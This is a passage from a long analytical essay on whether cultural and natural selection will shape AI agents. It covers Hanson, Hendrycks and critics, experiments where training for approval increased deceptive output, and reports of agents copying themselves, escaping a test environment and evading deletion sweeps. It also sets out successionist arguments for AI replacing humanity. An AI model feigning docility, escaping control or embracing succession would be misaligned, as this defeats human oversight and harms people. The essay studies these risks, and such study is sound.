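He would also let foundations reinvest all their returns for generations. Their growing wealth would push the rate of return down to the growth rate of the economy, and investors would then care more about the distant future. For example, a million dollars due in a hundred years is worth about $1,150 today at a 7% return, but about $52,000 at 3%.

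At that stage Hanson saw AI as only a supplement to these fixes. He explains in the interview that AIs will take their values from culture, as people do, so their values can drift too. Cheap copying would push them to subsistence wages, as it would ems, so selection among individual AIs would be strong. But that would repair only one of the four conditions. AI cultures might be no more varied than human ones, the world would change even faster, and AIs might inherit the human taste for cultural activism.

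By 2026 he was a bit more optimistic. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he argues that capitalism could drive the evolution of AI cultures strongly enough to end drift, provided that ems or broadly human-level AI arrive before civilization falls. His reason is that most people strongly oppose letting capitalism run more of human life, but seem to mind less if it runs much of the world of AIs.

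He names two attitudes that could block this. If people love AIs too much, they may give AIs rights that shield them from capitalism, much as the law shields humans. If people hate or fear AIs too much, they may require by law that AIs stay aligned with human culture. The AIs could not develop more adaptive cultures of their own, and he says in the interview that they would decline along with the human culture they had to follow. He hopes for a middle attitude that treats AIs as neither sacred nor satanic.

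Hanson treats keeping AI systems to human values as an obstacle, although it is what many safety researchers want most. His view makes sense only if human values are drifting so badly that preserving them does more harm than letting AI values diverge. He also concedes something to the interventionists, since both obstacles are laws that people might pass and enforce, and he worries about them because he thinks they could work, at least for a time.

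Even without such laws, competition among AIs might not produce the variety he wants. If a handful of developers made all the models, there could be billions of copies but only a few cultures. Selection would then be strong among individual AIs but weak among their cultures, the same imbalance he sees in human society.

### Adaptive for whom

A reader of the 2026 post objected that Hanson uses "adaptive" to mean several things. A trait can help a culture spread, help its members have children, or help an AI earn money for its owner. These can conflict. A company that demands long hours may beat its rivals while its employees have fewer children, and an AI culture might prosper by excluding humans altogether.

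In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson imagines someone whose actions make the colour purple more popular. If purple does nothing to help the rest of that person's habits and genes reproduce, those habits and genes will decline, and purple will eventually decline with them. In the long run, a trait lasts only as part of a package whose elements support each other.

But elements of culture can move from one package to another. Ivan points out that strict religious groups steadily lose members to secular society, and that European cities lasted for centuries although more people died in them than were born there. Suppose a strict group doubles each generation but 15% of its children leave, while the secular society they join would otherwise shrink by a quarter each generation. The secular society then settles at about 24% of the total population and grows as fast as the strict group. Hanson replies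 that people leave because they have a large and attractive civilization to join, and that once it has shrunk, those who leave may build nothing like it. If so, the share who leave would probably not stay at 15%.

The objection is harder to answer for AI. A firm's culture depends on human reproduction because the firm needs human employees, but a culture of AIs could do without it. Selection by customers might keep AIs useful to people as long as people do the buying, but that protection would weaken if AI firms traded mainly with each other.

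The advice to attach what you value to a winning package has a related problem, which is that what you value may slow the package's growth too much. Imagine two groups of equal size, identical except that one supports open inquiry, and suppose this slows its growth from 3% a year to 2%. After a century it makes up 27% of the total, and after five centuries less than 1%. Inquiry is safe only if its benefits to growth make up for the slowdown or if something stops the group from dropping it. In the interview Hanson says he isn't convinced that capitalism favors open inquiry, at least into abstract matters. He is surer that capitalism makes things adaptive.

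### Steering after all

In a note added to *On Evolved Values* the day he published it, Hanson wrote that there may be many possible equilibria, and that in some of them the behaviour that maximizes reproduction might also serve other values. For example, when the sales agents' regulator fined exaggeration, honesty became the more profitable policy. Hanson warns that it may be hard to maintain the right conditions for long, and that the equilibrium itself could drift. Even so, to keep something they value, people would have to maintain conditions that reward it rather than stop evolution. Whether institutions can maintain those conditions is an open question.

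In 2026 Hanson went further and wrote that Darwinian evolution is now unusually broken, which makes conscious analysis unusually good at working out how to be more adaptive. He has also described his most promising fixes as ways to replace accidental variation and selection of culture with deliberate steering. One reader replied that weak selection also removes the feedback that shows people when they have steered wrongly, so their analysis could become more consistent but less accurate. That is a fair worry about Hanson's plan, as it is about any plan that takes centuries to test.

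Hanson doubts that present governments can do this. He says China's leaders know that low fertility is a problem and have more power than most to change how people live, yet they are doing nothing on the scale required. That is evidence about existing institutions, and he proposes building better ones.

Hanson and the interventionists therefore disagree less about whether anyone can steer society than about which goal to steer it toward. Hanson wants people to steer toward whatever will survive, and accepts that a government able to do this would push citizens toward norms they had not chosen. A government competent enough to hold a society to that goal for centuries might also hold it to another, such as protecting human life or open inquiry. Hanson can answer that such a society would lose ground to rivals without that commitment, but if one government ruled the whole civilization, its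 only rivals would be aliens.

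## Whether AI agents undergo natural selection

In hoping that capitalism will shape AI cultures, Hanson assumes that AI agents evolve. The idea is old. As *The Selfish Machine* recounts, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. The current argument dates from Dan Hendrycks's 2023 paper, which biologists, philosophers and experimenters still start from. Few of them doubt that AI agents can meet the minimal conditions for selection, but they disagree about how strong the selection will be and what it will favour.

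### Hendrycks's two premises

Hendrycks bases his first premise, that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, on the history of the field. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and nobody could inspect its reasons in the same way. Developers of large language models discovered some of the models' abilities only after release. At each step developers gave up some understanding in exchange for performance, and Hendrycks expects competition to keep pushing them to do so.

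His second premise is that selection tends to favour selfishness. He calls an agent selfish if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whatever it intends. Suppose a company runs two agents, one easy to switch off and the other so entangled in daily operations that switching it off would be expensive. The company will probably keep the second one longer, even if neither agent wants to survive.

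Biologists know several ways in which selection can produce cooperation, but Hendrycks thinks they would mostly help AIs cooperate with each other. Returning favours to humans benefits AIs only while humans have something to offer. Helping relatives spreads one's own traits, but an AI's relatives are other AIs. Groups in which AIs support humans would lose to groups without humans. He also considers whether smarter AIs might become more moral. This would protect people only if moral truths can be discovered by reasoning, those truths are good for humans, and the AIs act on them.

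His definition of selfishness is so broad that an AI that takes over a person's job often counts as selfish, even though it may be doing exactly what its owner wants. Evidence that competition favours automation therefore does not by itself show that it favours agents that deceive their owners or resist being switched off.

Hendrycks, as an interventionist, proposes several remedies, including giving agents better goals. If developers think utilitarianism has a 40% chance of being right and two rival theories have 30% each, an AI could simulate a parliament with delegates in those proportions and follow the deal they reach. But training can teach an agent to pass tests and misbehave afterwards, much as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions only when software detected an inspection. Hendrycks would therefore add an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks harmful actions, and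 tools for detecting what a network is planning. He would also have regulators and coalitions of cooperative AIs restrain any agent that tries to dominate. He finds weaknesses in all of these measures and compares them to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, which can cover one another's holes.

### Breeding and blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that the minimal conditions tell us very little about what selection will produce. They use a later framework of Godfrey-Smith's in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. AI development is a marginal case of Darwinian evolution because developers borrow ideas from rival lineages and make large planned changes, whereas those in nature are small and random. Most importantly, people with some foresight decide which systems to keep.

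Boudry and Friederich call this domestication, which biologists usually define by human control over reproduction. Dog breeders killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding, and this severe selection made many breeds meek and obedient. So even if Hendrycks is right that selection on AIs will be strong, it doesn't follow that they will become selfish. In their view, he defines selection to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, which is not how GPT-4 led to GPT-5.

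They add that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Some breeders wanted vicious dogs, and an army may want lethal AIs.

A clever agent might subvert its own domestication by acting docile until its developers have chosen it. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an agent must already be selfish, so the argument is close to circular. This answer is weak because selection always works on variation that arose in some other way, and a little accidental selfishness would be enough to start with. Their better answer is that selection could build up this trait only if the trait grew over many generations without the developers noticing and selecting against it.

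### Competition among the breeders

A breeder who has to sell dogs breeds the kind that buyers will pay for. AI companies also have to compete for customers, and this competition might undo the domestication of AI systems even if every developer would prefer a docile system.

Boudry and Friederich use aviation and nuclear power to argue that competition need not make a technology less safe. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying became much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish crashes. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Critics of nuclear power expected that a race to build cheap reactors would erode safety, but nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has far more uses than a reactor, which will make it harder for regulators to list the ways it can fail,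 but see no reason why this would favour selfishness in particular.

Both examples are fair evidence against the idea that competition always makes technology more dangerous. But a plane crash is hard to hide and kills the airline's own customers, so aviation provides little evidence about traits that buyers can't see or that harm somebody else. In the earlier sales agent example, exaggeration spread because customers could not check what the agents told them.

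### Training for an audience's approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers select for approval alone. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and twenty readers simulated by GPT-4o mini, each with a different life story, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most readers preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. They compared the trained and untrained models on new items and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content.

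| Model and task (second method) | Wins against untrained model | Harmful content before | Harmful content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales: misrepresentation | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Qwen, social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media: disinformation | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. Human participants also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

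The headline percentages make the effect look larger than it is. El and Zou report a 14% rise in deceptive marketing for Llama, or about 27 misleading pitches in 1,024 instead of 23. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43% while its sales barely improved, so the false claims were not what won customers in that case. When they described the simulated readers by age, income and education instead of by life story, populism and misrepresentation still rose, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Buyers also could not find out that a claim was false and shop elsewhere next time.

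This is domestication in Boudry and Friederich's sense, because El and Zou controlled every step. Their results suggest that people who select AI agents for approval can also get some dishonesty, even when they ask for honesty.

### Selection among prompts

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tests selection more directly. The experimenters set up populations of twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded version of one from the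 five most profitable survivors. The agents did not know the rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not plan to win.

In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token, or piece of text, they produced. An agent that used the initial average of 309 tokens lost about 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. By the end, average use had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy from 37% to 10%.

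Accuracy collapsed in the second market even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers. This happened because selection had removed the prompts that encouraged the model to write out its working, which it needs to do to get such sums right. One surviving prompt contained the words "silence is mandatory". In eight of this market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populations in which they removed agents at random, and accuracy drifted up from 38% to 67%. The change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewording alone may make prompts more careful. If so, part of the improvement in the first market was not due to selection, and selection in the second market overcame an opposing drift.

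Both sides of the debate can use these results. Competition produced the careful agents that Boudry and Friederich would predict when answers were checked, but cheap and nearly useless ones when they weren't. Real buyers would soon abandon a calculator that is wrong nine times in ten, but they can't check every legal memo or medical summary as easily.

### Whether cooperation survives

Experiments with games more closely test Hendrycks's second premise, which is about selfishness. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play a game about a shared danger. Six players start with 40 units each and can pay into a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a disaster may wipe out everything they have kept. Whoever pays least in a group always has an expected payoff at least as high as the others', because all six face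 the same risk of disaster.

The researchers then calculated which model would spread if agents tended to copy those that earned more. In a population of six, the model that contributed least won, and groups reached the target less often. In a population of thirty, mixed at random into groups of six, a model that contributed exactly its fair share won when the risk of disaster was moderate or high.

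Population size matters because agents in a larger population can compare themselves with players in other groups. Suppose five players contribute 20 units each and the sixth contributes 18, leaving the pool two units short. If the chance of disaster is 90%, the five can expect to keep 2 units each and the sixth 2.2, so within that group the sixth player looks like the one to copy. But in a group where everyone contributes 20, everyone keeps 20. Compared with that result, contributing less looks like a very bad strategy.

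Other experiments give mixed results. In a study by Vallinder and Hughes that Pilgrim and colleagues describe, agents played a donation game for ten generations, and the better-performing half survived each time. Cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running on GPT-4o. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) extends work by Willis and colleagues, in which cooperative strategies usually came to dominate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9–14% of actions when agents competed to survive, but disappeared when all of them survived and competed only for mates. In the preliminary simulations of *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), costlier punishment moved the whole population to cooperative strategies.

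These results are enough to reject the claim that selection among AI agents always favours selfishness, but they are a poor guide to the long run. Most of the experiments cover no more than a few dozen generations. The simulations in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) run for 2,000 generations, but their simulated users only copy each other's choice of model and general attitude. When only the prompts evolve, selection can bring out only what the underlying model can already do, so these experiments can't show whether a drive for self-preservation would eventually appear. The experimenters also fix the rules in advance. Outside the experiments, people who dislike the results may change the rules, and so may people who profit from them.

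### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people may lose their power to set the rules. They think economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well largely because these systems could not function without human work. A person can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and because the buyer has earned money too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. If AIs do the work, people lose that income, and firms have less reason to make what people want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits likewise has less reason to listen to its citizens.

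Selection in this argument acts mainly on firms and governments. A firm that insists on human oversight is slower and more expensive than its rivals, and those who resist automation eventually lose their place to those who don't. This could happen even if every AI involved were perfectly obedient. Boudry and Friederich's reply therefore does not answer the argument, because a domesticated agent serves its owner, and competition still pushes the owner to automate. They also expect very advanced AIs to plan their own evolution rather than leave it to blind selection, but that foresight would protect people only if the AIs cared about them.

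The weak point is the claim that resisters must lose. If a law required every firm in a market to keep humans in charge, no firm there would fall behind its local rivals by complying. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making such rules harder to pass just as they became more necessary. That is plausible, but they have argued for it, not measured it. By their own figures, labour's share of income had hardly changed in over a century, so the process was not yet visible there when they wrote. They do not treat the outcome as inevitable and propose ways to slow or avert it, though they also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

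### Agents that copy themselves

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one important point, that blind selection could make AIs selfish and dangerous if they reproduced without human supervision and competed for computing power and money. Domestic animals that escape human control over their breeding become feral, and AIs might do the same.

Whether AI agents are close to undergoing natural selection became a subject of dispute in 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defend an earlier paper in which they distinguished a "breeder" scenario, where people control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, where nobody does. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, treats these as other names for domestication and going feral.

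Müller and colleagues think that even breeding can go wrong, because developers can test only how a complex system behaves and may miss rare disasters. For example, 10,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genetics. That is true, but a flawed model could harm far more people than a badly bred dog, because a company may run a million copies of it.

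Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but warn that it could make the ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry maintains that today's AIs remain fully domesticated. He argues that a language model that appears to deceive has nothing at stake, because the success of the deception does not affect its future copies. Readers of his essay objected that OpenAI agents had recently escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. They considered this a serious loss of control, but one that would become evolution only if the agents left varied copies, some of which lasted longer than others.

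Attempts to remove rogue copies of an AI agent could make matters worse. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports the claim that any imperfect control over AI reproduction will select for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. If there were 1,000 rogue copies, ten of them good at hiding, a sweep that deleted 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones would raise the hidden share from 1% to about a third. If the survivors then multiplied back to 1,000, a second sweep would raise it to 96%. But if the survivors couldn't copy themselves between sweeps, the second sweep would leave only two or three copies in total.

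It is therefore much easier to prevent this kind of evolution than to stop it later, and both camps agree on this. Boudry supports his opponents' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators would first need a measurable test for when a system has become able to evolve. They propose adding such a test to existing risk assessments and applying it to the whole system around a model, since a model that cannot copy itself may run inside software that can.

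## Mechanize's essay on a future already written

A ban on self-replicating agents assumes that governments can keep people from building something useful. In *The future of AI is already written*, published in October 2025, Barnett and colleagues argue that governments can't do this when a technology's advantages are large enough. They conclude that AI will take over virtually all human jobs, and that people can only choose whether to bring this about sooner or wait for others to.

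Their view is a form of technological determinism. The term covers both the claim that technologies arrive in an order nobody chooses and the claim that the technologies people have determine how they live. Most academic specialists hold that social groups shape technology as it develops, according to Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026). But politicians and computer scientists tend to talk about AI as if nobody could control it.

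### The company and its interest

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil worked at Epoch AI, a research group that measures what AI models can do, before they founded Mechanize in April 2025. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) valued their market at the total wages of the world's workers, around $60 trillion a year, including about $18 trillion in the United States. Some people who worry about AI were furious, and Fortune quotes Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, calling Besiroglu a traitor.

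The company started with software because a computer can check whether code works. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) describes its product as training environments for coding agents, each with a prompt, a working codebase and a grader. Google was then negotiating to hire some of the staff and license the technology. The deal was complete by September, according to *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (Sina, 2026), which relays a Business Insider report. Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August, and Guive Assadi, who coined the term "evolutionary future", was running what remained of Mechanize.

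The founders therefore stood to gain if engineers and investors believed them. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago argues that this invitation undermines their claim of inevitability, since nobody needs to recruit for something that will happen anyway. He compares the founders to Marx, who called the workers' revolution a law of history but then wrote a pamphlet to help start it.

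Barnett and his co-founders say that the destination is fixed but the date is not, so they don't contradict themselves by hiring people who could bring the date forward. Drago has an interest too, because his own company is building the kind of AI he recommends, so the arguments have to be judged on their evidence.

### Simultaneous invention

Different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the method that the aluminium industry still uses. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design later the same day. Barnett and colleagues also cite the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought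 such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science and that single discoveries needed special explanation.

Mechanize also cites GPT-4 as a recent case. Judging by the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue, enough computing power to train a model like it first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

These cases are good evidence that few inventors are irreplaceable, and so that one team's restraint would barely delay an invention. They are much weaker evidence about whether a society could stop an invention, because nobody was trying to stop Hall and Héroult. Suppose ten teams are working on the same problem and each has a 20% chance of solving it in any year. The expected wait is about 1.12 years. If one team gives up on principle, the wait grows by less than two weeks. But if a law that binds all ten cuts each team's chance to 1%, the expected wait is more than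 ten years.

A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out anything nobody invented, so it can't show how often a possible technology fails to appear. The date when enough computing power became available for GPT-4 depended on how much people had chosen to spend on chips. Drago points out that some early choices in AI were not made for profit. Google published the design behind today's language models, and donors funded OpenAI when it was a nonprofit. He thinks such decisions brought advanced AI decades closer.

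### Civilisations that developed apart

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, cities laid out in grids, the concept of zero, cotton clothing, currency, tax officials, hereditary nobles and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They also compare the eyes of vertebrates with those of octopuses and their relatives. The two kinds of eye evolved independently but have much the same parts.

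Drago replies with the example of the wheel. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never on carts, although the Maya built paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago answers that a handcart needs no animal, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. He also mentions Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost for nearly two thousand years, and the large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas where people never developed a bureaucratic state.

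If the historians are right about draught animals, the wheel fits the idea that people facing the same constraints find the same solutions. But constraints differ from place to place, so this weaker idea doesn't support the founders' claim that inventions come in a fixed order.

Another problem with the comparison with Spain is that even when two societies are on the same path, what happens to them can depend on which is further along. By 1519 the Spanish had ocean-going ships, steel and guns, and the Aztecs had none of them. The Aztecs might have developed all three in another thousand years, but that would not have helped them against the Spanish.

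### Whether a society can decline a useful technology

The essay's image of a stream flowing into a valley depends mostly on the claim that those who refuse a powerful technology fall behind competitors who adopt it. Barnett and colleagues accept that nuclear power is a partial exception, and explain that it was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas do nearly the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. The essay also cites Britain's failure to stop people abroad from copying its industrial machines, and the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years.

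The last two examples show that a design is hard to contain once somebody has it, but preventing its development is a different matter. Human cloning is a case of prevention, and the founders set it aside because it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. A better test would be cases where governments did hold back something militarily useful.

Drago complains that the position is unfalsifiable, because whether a technology's advantages count as decisive depends on whether people end up building it. This is fair if the size of the advantage is judged only afterwards. But the essay names criteria that can be checked in advance: whether the benefits are quick, whether they are very large and whether there is a close substitute. By those criteria, AI looks hard to give up. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a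 thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

### Choosing what comes first

Differential technological development means speeding up some technologies relative to others, usually so that a remedy arrives before the harm. Drago observes that nothing in physics requires tools for attacking computers to come before tools for defending them. His main example is solar and wind power, which could not compete with coal at first. Governments and investors paid for them anyway, and costs fell as production grew.

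The mechanism is a learning curve. Suppose solar power costs three times as much as coal and gets 20% cheaper each time total output doubles. After five doublings its cost has fallen by about two thirds and it is slightly cheaper than coal. Someone has to pay the difference until output has grown 32-fold, but after that people buy solar because it is cheaper.

He hopes for something similar with AI that helps people work instead of replacing them. Such AI could include models trained to serve a single person and draw on what that person knows, cheap models that small groups run on their own machines, and very capable systems for narrow tasks, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He thinks these tools have to be built early, because ordinary people will stop being valuable customers once they lose their wages.

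Renewable energy is a less helpful precedent than it seems, because a solar panel and a coal plant produce the same electricity, and Mechanize's founders already concede that technology is easy to steer when there is a close substitute. The question for AI is whether a person with a tool can match a machine that needs no person. When Drago wrote, he could point out that agents were unreliable and tools were already useful, but that argument has weakened as agents have improved. Learning curves don't answer the question either, because automated systems also get cheaper with use. Drago admits that his approach may not work.

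Even so, his point about order holds. If two technologies will both exist eventually, people may still be able to decide which arrives first, and the stream image gives no reason to think the order is unimportant.

### From the technology to the society

Even if full automation does arrive, the essay's opening claim that the future course of civilisation is already fixed also depends on the existence of a technology determining what people's lives are like with it. In the earlier example, the honest sales agents and the exaggerating ones are equally automated, and the cases of aluminium and the telephone don't help predict which kind a firm will end up with.

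The same technology has often had different effects in different settings. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but a script with thousands of characters made it expensive to use, and movable type changed Europe far more than it had changed China. A determinist can correctly reply that digital type now handles Chinese easily, so Chinese printing eventually reached the same outcome, but many generations lived and died before it did.

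Single decisions can matter as well. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Had he reported an attack, nuclear war might have followed. Most decisions have little effect on history, but a few have effects too large for other decisions to cancel out. Petrov's case shows that one decision could prevent the future the essay predicts from ever arriving, though it doesn't show that people can choose a better technology.

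The most awkward reply for Mechanize is *Water Above the Ocean*, by a self-described technological determinist. It accepts that the way people produce things shapes how they live. Rice needs shared irrigation and wheat doesn't, so rice-growing societies have to cooperate more. Ploughing rewards physical strength more than hoeing does, and cultures that used the plough became more patriarchal. Countries rich in oil or minerals often treat their citizens badly, because the government can live off the resource. That reasoning supports Kulveit and colleagues' worry about governments that no longer need their citizens' work. So a consistent determinist should worry about full automation, and Mechanize needs a separate argument for its essay's cheerful ending.

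Barnett, one of the founders, has expressed such worries. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett guessed that human wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100 years. Mechanize answers that people can live on investments, charity or government support, and that rich countries already redistribute income on a huge scale. Barnett has also written that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and that AI could then be bad for them.

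Someone can believe that automation is inevitable and still think that people will decide who owns the machines and who benefits from them. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them in wages. Automation then triples output to 300, and wages fall to zero. A 20% tax on output, shared among the former workers, would give them the same 60 units as before, and a 40% tax would double their income. With the same machines but no tax, they would have only what they own or what others give them.

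It's unclear whether they would decide well. Mechanize cites Qatar as an example of shared wealth, and Drago replies that most states that depend on a resource have done worse. The differences among these states are evidence against a fixed outcome.

The route can matter even when the end is the same. *Water Above the Ocean* argues that Britain was always going to lose its empire because it was too small to run one forever. But Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. India still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. This also suggests that the effects of early choices can last, though a few former colonies are a small sample.

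### What a delay is worth

*Water Above the Ocean* answers the stream image by noting that a good deal of the world's water is not in the ocean but in lakes, clouds and ice. Some of that ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years, so "only delay" can mean a very long time. The Amish have likewise kept out of much of modern life, but they are a minority protected by a larger state. Their example is therefore better evidence that a group can hold out than that a whole civilisation can.

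A shorter delay could still be worthwhile if people used it to prepare, but it would also hold up the medical cures that Barnett and colleagues expect from automation. Suppose, for illustration, that the cures would save ten million lives a year. A five-year delay would then mean 50 million deaths that the cures would have prevented. If the delay also lowered by one percentage point the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people alive, it would save 80 million lives on average, more than it lost. The break-even point is a reduction of about 0.6 of a percentage point. A delay that nobody used to make AI safer would fall short of that and lose more lives than it saved.

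None of these numbers depends on whether automation is inevitable. A person can favour delaying automation or speeding it up whether they think it is certain to arrive or could be stopped forever. In *You Better Mechanize*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the decision to found the company to other beliefs. The founders, he says, think that human-level AI is fairly far off, that its problems will be easy to solve and that going faster won't make them harder. He thinks these beliefs are wrong but finds the decision understandable for people who hold them. The founders would need to defend these beliefs, because if their work brings the cures forward, it brings the dangers forward too, and they can't take credit for the cures while calling the dangers inevitable.

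The essay also argues that others will build the technology anyway. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling the uranium it controlled. The warning led to the Manhattan Project, which set out to build a bomb before Germany did. Technology and Society notes that Germany never mounted a sustained effort. The scientists had good reason to be afraid, and the Soviet Union did test a bomb in 1949, helped by what its spies had learned from the American project. But the race with Germany was largely one-sided, and people who now say that a rival will build something regardless may also be overestimating their rival's effort.

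## The view that AI should succeed humanity

Mechanize's founders expect machines to take over work and people to live well on the proceeds. Successionists expect AI to replace humanity, and they approve. Kulveit and colleagues predict a permanent loss of human influence much like the one successionists describe, but call it an existential catastrophe. Successionists therefore need a further argument that the outcome they predict is good, and the main successionist authors give quite different ones.

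### Moravec's mind children

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that machines would learn to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Human DNA would then be "out of a job", because culture would pass from machine to machine.

In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) estimated when desk computers would match the human brain's computing power. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying ten results a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to reproduce one result, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. He multiplied by 10,000 to get ten trillion for the whole brain, about a million times what a desk computer could then do. Computing power per dollar had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years, so desk computers would need about forty more years to catch up.

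Moravec's approval depends on seeing future machines as humanity's kin. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) quotes him as calling them "ourselves in more potent form". He also wanted living people to take part, and he imagined a procedure for it. A robot surgeon scans the top layer of a patient's brain and writes a program that models it. The patient presses a button to let the program stand in for the tissue. If she notices no difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the tissue and goes on to the next layer, until the whole mind runs on a computer. But Moravec expected such minds to trade memories and skills until each remembered mostly other people's experiences, so people who joined the succession this way would hardly remain themselves.

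Elon University records Moravec saying in 1995 that reversing technology would be a bigger disaster because "most of us would starve". He was arguing that it would be harmful, not that it was impossible. He ends *Mind Children* by writing that evolution is blind, but people have acquired partial sight and can use it to guide evolution if they choose.

The British philosopher Nick Land's essay *Meltdown* (1994) makes a harsher forecast, in which capitalism and computing form a single runaway process that nothing human survives. Land later argued that a mind devoted to improving its own intelligence will outcompete a mind with any other goal. He sides with intelligence because, he argues, people have no better guide to doing the right thing. But a guide's value depends on where it leads, so this argument gives no reason to welcome an intelligence that leads away from everything people care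 about.

### From the point of view of the universe

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Alberta, argues in four steps that succession is inevitable. First, no government or organization gives humanity a single dominant view of how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

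Sutton's conclusion also covers a future run by people who have augmented themselves with AI. The last step of his argument is the weakest. Intelligence gave humans power over other animals, but the most intelligent people seldom rule, because law, property and numbers matter too. The first step describes the present, and Sutton would like it to stay true. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) urges people to avoid centralized control based on fear and to seek decentralized cooperation. Doing so would preserve one of the conditions that he says make succession inevitable.

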